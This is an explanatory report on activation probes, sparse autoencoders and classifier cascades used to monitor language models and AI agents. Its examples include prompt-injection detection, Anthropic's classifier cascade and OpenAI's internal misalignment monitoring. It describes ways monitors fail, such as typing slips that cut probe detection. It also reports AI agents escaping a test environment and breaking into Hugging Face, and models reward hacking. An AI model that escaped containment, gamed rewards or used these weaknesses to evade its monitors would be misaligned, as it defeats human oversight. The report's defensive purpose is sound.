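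In principle, an SAE can't add information about an input. Its approximation loses some detail, so a classifier with unlimited training data should do at least as well on the original numbers. SAE features can help when training data are scarce or unrepresentative, as Rakuten's synthetic messages were, because the SAE has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text which patterns often occur together. In another experiment, Goodfire mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in the training set, and SAE probes were generally less affected than probes on the original numbers.

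Goodfire suggests several other explanations:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- Its SAE had 8 times as many features as the model has activations per token, while most earlier ones had 32 times as many. A larger SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, and a small training set might include only some of them.
- The probes labelled single tokens. The earlier studies classified whole prompts, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.
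- Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution.

Fomin's own results suggest that the answer also depends on the model. He tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets they were not trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on raw activations reached an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE probe reached 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. The SAE for Llama had 32 times as many features as activations, which is consistent with Goodfire's suggestion about size, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

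The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that studies on this question differ in how they combine tokens, which features and classifier they use, and what they compare the SAE with. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, found that the apparent advantage of SAEs that combined several tokens shrank once they added attention probes to the comparison. Goodfire also included attention probes, but these still performed worse than the SAEs. It would be sensible for the bank to try both kinds of probe on a labelled sample of its own traffic, since fitting a probe is quick once the model has a trained SAE.

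### What probes learn from their training data

Engineers can see and plan for differences in length and the use of synthetic text, but it is harder to notice that a probe has learned the wrong thing from its examples. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if all the emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can predict the label from the email format alone.

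Researchers usually test a probe on prompts held back at random from the same datasets it was trained on. Fomin's Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.996 on this test. When he instead left one whole dataset out of training, tested on it, and repeated this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Results for single datasets varied widely. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of one collection of harmless instructions and 17% of ordinary business emails. It detected 99% of the attacks in a dataset aimed at AI agents, while a probe on a small Qwen model detected none of them.

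A separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time, so the shortcut was available. It is less clear whether the shortcut explains the drop, because Fomin identified 14 SAE features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and removing them hardly changed the result. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap either. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, but a finding that probes generalise poorly would not obviously help the company's sales.

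An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (2025), found even larger drops. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If a customer worried about fraud asks the bank's assistant how criminals steal card details, a probe with this weakness could flag the question as an attack.

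Shortcuts can also come from the way an experiment is set up. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injection in the text an AI agent reads. The standard test compares the moment when the agent reads the planted instructions with other moments in the same conversations. In the study's simulated applications, the planted text appears at predictable moments and lengthens the text the agent reads. A simple formula using seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. Probes trained in the standard way scored little better.

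*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) raised the same doubt about agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The 0.998 AUC may reflect how the added text looked rather than its malicious content, and the test used only 20 runs.

### Better training data and better readings

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added harmless training examples that matched the attacks in everything except the planted instructions. Some were the same moment in the same conversation without the added text, and others had harmless text in the attack's format. In applications that the probes had seen in training, this cut the false alarm rate on the clean conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. The bank could similarly write a matching legitimate request for each takeover attempt, such as one from a customer who has really lost their phone and needs to change the number on the account.

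In applications that were not in their training data, the new probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they detected only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for standard probes. They raised fewer false alarms than standard probes partly because their scores were lower overall. A lower threshold could recover some of the missed attacks, since the new probes were still somewhat better than the standard ones at ranking attacks above their harmless counterparts.

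In other cases, a probe fails even though the activations contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did well when trained and tested on the same dataset but worse when tested on another, especially one with long answers. So the activations showed which answers were correct in each dataset, but the pattern that showed this differed between datasets.

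Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find the part of the pattern that stays the same across datasets. They restricted deception probes to a few of the directions along which the training activations varied most. With the right directions, the probes did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing the directions without already knowing the answers is harder. When a language model chose them by reading examples, the method closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

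Some shifts do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had mixed up which detail in a prompt belonged to which entity. The researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material, one at a time, without refitting the probes. On all six models, the probes still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes for errors in generated code stayed well above chance on a different benchmark. Live traffic is a harder test because many things change at once, and a probe that performs well above chance can still produce too many false alarms for a bank.

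Typing mistakes can make a probe miss malicious prompts, depending on which tokens it reads. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three ordinary slips per message, such as a wrong neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. A probe that read only the last token of the message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1% before the slips were added, and 85.4% afterwards. Its AUC fell by only about half a point, so a team that looked at AUC alone would have missed the problem.

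Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. Averaging smooths out typing mistakes, which is another reason to prefer windows to single tokens, although it also hides short attacks in long documents. Alternatively, the software can add a short fixed text after the customer's message and read the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of a typing mistake has mostly faded. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The serving engine discards the added text from its KV cache before the model replies, so the customer's answer does not change.

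The added text can also help with unfamiliar attacks. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, asked the model to classify the message, but read its activations instead of waiting for an answer. This raised AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets the probe was not trained on. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious. Attention probes and MultiMax also improved. The gain was small on the Qwen model, where the probes already had little room to improve, and the best wording varied by type of probe. The bank would have to compare a few wordings on its own data and refit the probe to activations read at the new position.

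## Thresholds, cascades and the cost of false alarms

A probe gives each request a score, and the company running it must decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Suppose a chatbot company receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its probe misses 20% of the harmful requests and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 80 harmful requests and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 1.6% of its alarms are correct.

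The same probe would look excellent on a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. It would catch 800 of the harmful requests and raise, on average, half a false alarm, so more than 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. The probe has the same error rates in the product, but harmless requests there outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on this ratio:

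precision = r·c / [ r·c + (1 − r)·f ]

Here r is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), c is the share of harmful requests caught, and f is the false positive rate. An alarm multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by c/f. In the example, c/f is 1,600, which raises the odds from 1:100,000 to only about 1:62. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the company would have to flag no more than one harmless request in 125,000 while still catching 80% of harmful ones.

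Accuracy on live traffic is an even worse guide. The probe classifies 99.95% of all requests correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of them correctly.

Detectors with similar F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, can also differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their guard model, a small language model that screens prompts and replies, came within one F1 point of the strongest open guard but flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They are describing their own product, but the arithmetic is plausible. Suppose two detectors each catch 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and one flags 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts while the other flags 20. Their F1 scores are 92.8% and 93.8%. On 10 million harmless requests a day, the first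 would raise 200,000 more false alarms than the second.

Small test sets cannot measure such low rates. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples could still have a false positive rate of 0.1%, twice the rate in the example. A team needs roughly 200,000 harmless examples to measure a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what the company does after an alarm. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, an alarm is worth raising when

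p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a bank spends $5 on staff review of each alarm and loses $5,000 on each account takeover it misses. An alarm is then worth raising whenever the probability of a takeover is above about 0.1%, so a detector with a precision of 1.6% could easily pay for itself. If the bank instead locked the customer's account after every alarm, each false alarm would cost far more, and the bank would need a higher threshold.

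At five minutes each, reviewing 5,080 alarms a day would take 423 hours, or the full working day of about 53 people. Reviewers who see only one real attack in every 60 or so alarms may also start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly.

Companies weigh false alarms and misses differently. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless requests. Rakuten cared more about misses because its filter, according to the technology podcast Latent Space, keeps private data from reaching outside providers.

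The inequality works only if p is a realistic probability, and a probe's raw score often is not. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an input from that mix is harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same score means odds of about 1 to 1,000. The bank can correct for this if it knows the base rate, but for rare attacks it may have only a rough guess.

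### Adding a second stage

A cascade screens everything with a detector that needs little compute and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. The table continues the example with invented but consistent figures for the second stage. The second detector correctly flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives. It wrongly flags 5% of the 5,000 original false alarms, which are the hardest harmless cases, but only 0.05% of easier harmless cases.

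| Design | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms a day | Precision | Requests the second stage reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% | None |
| Second stage checks the probe's alarms | 72 | 250 | 22% | 5,080 |
| Probe with a lower threshold, then second stage | 81 | 500 | 14% | About 500,000 |

Checking the original alarms removes most of the false ones but also loses eight real attacks. The other cascade recovers these by lowering the probe's threshold until it catches 90 attacks and flags 5% of harmless traffic. That rate would be unacceptable if every flag led to a refusal, but here the second stage only has to read that 5%. In both cascades, attacks the probe misses never reach the second stage.

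The benefit of a second stage depends on how well it handles the cases the first stage got wrong. If both detectors have learned to treat any mention of card theft as an attack, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms. A company therefore has to test the second stage on escalated cases, because its error rate on ordinary traffic will understate how often it gets those cases wrong.

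Systems also differ in which cases they pass to a second stage. OpenAI has used a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute to examine the conversations that are. This is less likely to miss an unusual attack involving the topic, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and defers the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases deferred, the cascade had a lower measured error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

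### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed it. The classifiers are called constitutional because Anthropic generates their training data from a written set of rules, or constitution.

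The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It added 23% to the cost of computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The team then tried a single exchange classifier, a language model that reads the reply together with the prompt, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. This was more robust but cost about 50% more than the team's updated version of the earlier design. Two cascades followed:

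| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (updated version) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first stage accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's compute. It was a language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, but it read every exchange, while the second stage read about 10% of them. If running the second stage on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 1/3 and the whole cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43.

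The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which adds almost no compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction the team reports over the earlier cascade. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier.

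For escalated exchanges, the software combines the probe's score with that of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The team tested this combination on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. The team chose the best weights on the same exchanges it used for testing, which slightly inflated the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

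False alarms can affect some users more than others, and an average refusal rate doesn't show this. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A customer who asks for recipes may never get a false refusal, while a chemist might get several a month.

### Scoring a reply while it streams

Chatbots usually show a reply as the model writes it, so holding the reply until a safeguard has checked all of it would make users wait. Anthropic's probe instead scores the exchange at every token, and an alarm blocks the rest of the reply. Each token therefore adds another chance of a false alarm, much as each extra window does in a long prompt.

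To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's raw scores, during training by averaging them over the last 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +20, the average is −0.6, so the spike does not push it above zero. If sixteen tokens in a row score +2, the average is +2. The live system instead uses an exponential moving average, in which each new score counts for a fixed share and older scores gradually fade. The software can then store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. But with any smoothing, a few harmful tokens may appear before the average rises far enough.

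Training a probe to score unfinished replies raises another problem, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson before one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half of the exchanges that start this way are labelled harmful. But the opening is harmless and should score low.

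The team therefore gives each position t in the exchange its own weight in the training error:

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

where z̄(t) is the smoothed score at that position, τ is a constant that the team set to 1, and the sum runs over all positions s. A position that scores +3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, a single confident mistake gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one such mistake would cut off a real user's reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

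### From public chats to shadow deployment

To compare the classifiers fairly, the team set each one's threshold to refuse the same share, 0.1%, of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It then measured how many recorded attacks each one missed. Nearly all conversations in such a collection are harmless, so a team can count almost every refusal as a false alarm without labelling the conversations.

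Refusal rates on public chats only roughly predict refusal rates in production. The single exchange classifier, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic, and the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073%. Anthropic saw fewer refusals than predicted, but a company whose customers ask more technical questions than WildChat's users could see more.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment, meaning that the system processed production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. It would have refused 0.05% of this traffic. If the probe had refused every exchange it escalated, there would have been more than 100 times as many refusals.

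The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved, because the updated version of the older design had already reached 0.073%. The two intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one. The new design's main advantage is that it uses less compute. The rates include both correct refusals and false alarms, but most refusals are probably false alarms if harmful requests are as rare as in the earlier example.

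A shadow deployment is much less useful for measuring misses. In the example, the probe misses 20 attacks among nearly 10 million unflagged requests a day, so reviewers would have to read about 500,000 of them to find one. Sampling requests that score just below the threshold should find missed attacks with less reading, but it will not find attacks that the detector scores as completely harmless.

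Testers hired by Anthropic spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight test questions. The rate of serious weaknesses, 0.005 per thousand attempts, was the lowest of the four systems, but one case is too few to support a ranking. At the earlier cascade's rate, the testers would have found only 1.7 on average in the same number of attempts. The evidence that the final system is more robust is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is similarly robust and uses far less compute.

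Everyone on the team works at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check the production figures. But the company appears to rely on the technique. In November 2026, Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

### Monitoring AI agents

Companies now also use probes to monitor AI agents for dangerous actions, such as changing a password or connecting to a forbidden server. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade that the company uses internally. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that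 the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in at Hugging Face through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what had happened. The replay also doesn't measure how often harmless runs would trigger the same alert. A September incident is better evidence because the system detected it live. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

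A false alarm in this setting takes up staff time or interrupts a training run, but no customer sees a refusal. OpenAI can therefore set lower thresholds inside the company than in a public chatbot. A bank whose agents move customers' money would have less room to lower its thresholds, since each false alarm could delay a legitimate payment.

The base rate matters for agent probes too. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that predict whether an agent is about to make a risky tool call. They were 90.3% accurate on one open model and 88.5% on another. If a probe were right 90% of the time for both risky and safe calls, and one call in 1,000 were risky, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Such a probe could still be useful as the first layer of a cascade, but it should not block actions by itself.

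Companies that host open-weight models for others could also offer probes, because they have access to the models' activations. Baseten, for example, serves Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 with a million-token context window. A host would have to calibrate its probes' thresholds on sessions of that length as well as on short prompts.

### What an alarm tells its reader

An alarm from a probe means that the model's activations resemble those it produced on examples that someone labelled as harmful. This can justify blocking a reply or starting a review, but it does not explain why the model answered as it did. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. It finds that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour, though the signal may not cause it. This is a more modest finding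 than the title suggests, since it does not show that the model is aware of cheating.

Booth writes that a probe fires when the model "thinks" about a particular concept, so an alarm alone proves little. A bank's assistant has to represent the idea of fraud whether a worried customer or a criminal asks about it, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score which one did.

A probe might also be detecting information that anyone could find by reading the conversation. In the LessWrong study, the internal features that helped predict risky tool calls included signals for password changes, login procedures and access permissions. The post raises the possibility that the probes partly recover textual evidence already available to the agent. If so, they may still be an efficient way to find it, but they add little to what a reviewer could learn from the transcript.

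Cascades do not fully explain what they flag. Anthropic's final score is a weighted sum of two numbers, neither of which comes with a reason. OpenAI's later layers come closer to an explanation, because a model or a person reads the transcript and describes the sequence of actions. But that description relies on the agent's visible reasoning and behaviour, so it has the limits of those records and does not show which internal computation led to the action.

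## Products made of several components that change over time

Most transparency methods examine one model, but a bank's customer uses a product made of many parts. These parts pass text and numbers to one another, and the bank and its suppliers change them at different times. An explanation of one part can be correct without showing why the customer got a wrong answer.

### One request through the bank's assistant

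Suppose again that a customer asks the assistant why the bank refused their loan. A router, a small classifier that decides which part of the system handles a message, sends the question to the lending assistant. The software adds the system prompt, the bank's standing instructions to the language model, which include a rule to follow the lending policy. A search program retrieves three paragraphs of that policy. The language model then makes a tool call (a request to another program), receives the credit model's score and the main reason for it, missed payments, and writes a reply. An output filter checks the reply for private or offensive content.

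The reply correctly cites missed payments, but adds that the customer must earn at least $40,000 before applying again. The bank abolished that minimum last year but forgot to remove the old policy from its document store.

SHAP values for the credit model would correctly show that missed payments lowered the score. Deleting parts of the prompt would correctly show that the sentence about income came from a policy paragraph. The filter correctly passed the reply, which contains nothing private or offensive. None of this would reveal that the policy paragraph was out of date, because the mistake lies in how the bank maintains its documents.

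*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that nobody can directly compare or combine explanations of different components. In the bank's case, SHAP values are in credit-score points, prompt attributions are changes in probability, and the search program ranks paragraphs by similarity to the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of errors for systems that answer from retrieved documents, since a wrong answer can have many causes.

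The bank can narrow down the cause by changing one component at a time and rerunning the request. If the income requirement disappears once the current policy replaces the old one, the old paragraph contributed to the error. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) suggests that the system prompt may have contributed too. The paper collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then gave the model an outdated one. With the outdated document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

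Putting dates on documents did not help much. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, which made little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The bank should therefore store an expiry date with each paragraph and exclude expired paragraphs from the search. Finding nothing may even be better than finding an old rule, because *HoH* (2025) found that models given only outdated passages produced more harmful answers than models given nothing relevant.

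### What a trace must record

To rerun a request with one component changed, the bank needs a trace, a record of what each component received and produced.

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Router | Version, score, threshold and chosen route |
| System prompt | Full text |
| Document search | Search query, version of the document store, and the text and rank of each retrieved paragraph |
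| Language model | Version, number format, sampling settings, random seed, complete prompt and complete reply |
| Tool call | Data sent, result received, version of the credit model |
| Output filter | Version, score, threshold and any change to the reply |

The trace should include the retrieved text, since a link would open the current version of the document. It should also include the thresholds, because a reply that scored 0.8 might have been blocked in March and allowed in June. It should record the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, including which of several likely tokens the software picks. Rounding can change a reply even when the seed is the same, so the bank also has to save the original reply. If the bank rents the model, it may not be able to record the seed or the exact model version.

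A trace of technical events can look normal even when the product has failed the customer. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) assessed 107 sessions with an AI agent and flagged 55 of them, but its execution checks flagged only 6. A monitor that relied on those checks would have missed 89% of the problem sessions. Users' next actions were more revealing, since they repeated their request after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. The bank could add this signal to its traces at almost no cost.

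### Why probes, SAEs and circuits belong to one checkpoint

Model versions matter most for methods that read activations. Training fits a linear probe's weights w to the activations of one checkpoint. If an update changes the activations for the same message from x to x′, the probe's raw score changes by w·(x′ − x). An SAE also depends on the checkpoint it was trained on, and its feature labels describe what the features responded to in that checkpoint. A circuit describes how model components influence one another under one set of weights.

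How much an update harms an unchanged probe depends on how the activations move, and even a large rotation can leave it usable. Tsatsos works out a simple case in which the scores for harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width. If an update rotates the direction that separates the two groups by an angle θ, the unchanged probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation that a new probe would achieve. At 30°, that fraction is 87%, and a probe that would otherwise have an AUC of 0.90 would still reach about 0.87.

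### Experiments on frozen probes

In the broadest test, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data, requests with serious consequences, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. The study produced 2,520 usable comparisons across twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training samples.

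Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a large drop, in 43% to 54% of comparisons, while quantisation did so in only 1% to 3%. Fine-tuning also left about 14% of the probes with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan classed as unusable. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A bank that adapts an open model to its own products might well use LoRA.

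Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. AUC also understated the loss in detection at the strict thresholds that products need. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

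Tsatsos's results were more reassuring. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction separating harmful requests from others rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the main set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

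The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe also came from that dataset. Tsatsos averaged activations over eight tokens, whereas Duan read only the last token, a method that may be more sensitive to an update. A bank with a probe for personal data should give more weight to Duan's results.

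Even in Tsatsos's experiment, where AUC stayed stable, the probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models. They flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the original models. AUC does not change if every score rises by the same amount, so a company that checked only AUC after an update could approve a probe that makes its product refuse many more customers.

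Where a probe is applied also matters. In a small additional test, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUC after updates, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how six base models and their post-trained versions get from reading a text to answering a question about it. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. Most of that change appeared at the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer. An unchanged probe score on a customer's message is therefore poor evidence that the assistant will answer as it did before.

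### SAEs and circuits after an update

SAEs also transfer unevenly. Tsatsos cites 2024 work in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. When the transferred SAE's approximations replaced the chat model's activations, the model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for the chat-trained SAE. On an early Gemma model, a transferred SAE reconstructed activations poorly. A 2026 study he cites found that reconstruction across three model families was 7% to 8% worse after transfer, and that features stayed relevant but activated in different patterns.

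Fine-tuning may affect only a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics and found that most of the change occurred in a small subset of features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps an SAE fixed and uses changes in its features to measure how far training has moved the model. This can show which features need checking, but an old SAE has no feature for a concept the model learned later.

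If the bank also wants to use a feature to explain or control replies, checking that it still activates on the right inputs is not enough. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) identified features in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, that responded to particular names. When he reworded the prompts, the features could respond as before but have a much weaker effect on the next word. He did not test changes to the model's weights, but an update could also weaken a feature's effect without changing when it activates.

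In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on arithmetic and similar tasks and extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints. Relative to the size of the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components. An old circuit diagram might therefore still show most of the right components but many wrong connections. The changes became smaller as training went on, so a circuit from a late checkpoint should need less revision than one from an early one.

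### What to redo at each update

| Change | Refit | Retest | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the rented language model | Probes, SAEs and circuits for that model | Thresholds, replies to test questions, prompt attributions | The developer for anything that needs activations, the bank for the rest |
| The bank fine-tunes a model it hosts | Probes, and SAEs if they reconstruct activations badly | Thresholds, feature names, replies | The bank |
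| The bank edits the system prompt or documents | Usually nothing | Alarm rates and replies | The bank |
| The bank refits the credit model | SHAP values, from the new model | Whether the main reasons for sample applicants have changed | The bank |

Editing the system prompt belongs in the table even though it doesn't change the weights. The activations for each token depend on the tokens before it, so new instructions at the start of a prompt can alter the activations for everything the customer writes.

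Refitting a probe may not require new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scored the mapped activation A·x′ instead of the new activation x′. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but probes for personal data and harmful requests returned almost to their original level. The new model evidently still encoded the information, but along a different direction. A company using this method must keep the old checkpoint, or at least its activations on a fixed set of prompts.

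A bank that rents its model cannot do any of this. If the developer changes the model behind the interface, the bank can observe the change only through the model's replies, and only the developer can refit any probe it offers. The bank can ask the same test questions every day and look for changes, but it would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one reply in 1,000. A contract can help more by requiring the developer to give notice of changes and keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one.

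### Which step of an agent's work to explain

With an AI agent, changes also occur within a single task, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the bank's agent is arranging a repayment plan and at step 5 records a customer's monthly income as their annual income. At step 50, it rejects a plan the customer can afford. An attribution for step 50 would correctly identify the low income figure as the reason, and every step after the fifth might be sensible given that figure.

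Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, measured how hard it is to find the step that caused an agent's run to fail. They collected 1,140 failed runs in programming, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, and had people mark the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Half of these errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run. In one run, an agent treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the food budget but not the one in the room price.

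The best automated method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It first searches the run for suspicious steps, then compares them with earlier instructions to see whether the error was already there. Pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so some of the method's apparent mistakes may be defensible readings of the run. The main comparison used only one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might do better.

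*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with trace reviews, using agents that served airline customers and searched the web. SHAP and LIME showed which kinds of behaviour correlated with success across many runs, but not which rule an agent had broken in a particular run. A language model that checked each trace against a checklist could identify the violation. Agents lost track of the current situation 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Finding an error with a checklist does not show that the error caused the failure.

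A stronger test is to correct the suspected step and restart the agent from there. If the bank's agent accepts the plan in nine of ten restarts with the correct income but only one of ten with the misread income, the misreading probably determined the outcome. The bank would have to restore the agent's memory and simulate its tools, since it can't send a real payment ten times.

### Combining scores over a session

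A monitor for an agent has to turn many scores into one decision. Using the highest score catches a single blatant action, but it produces more false alarms on long runs, as it does on long prompts. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, a run of 145 steps (the median in LongRCA Bench) has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

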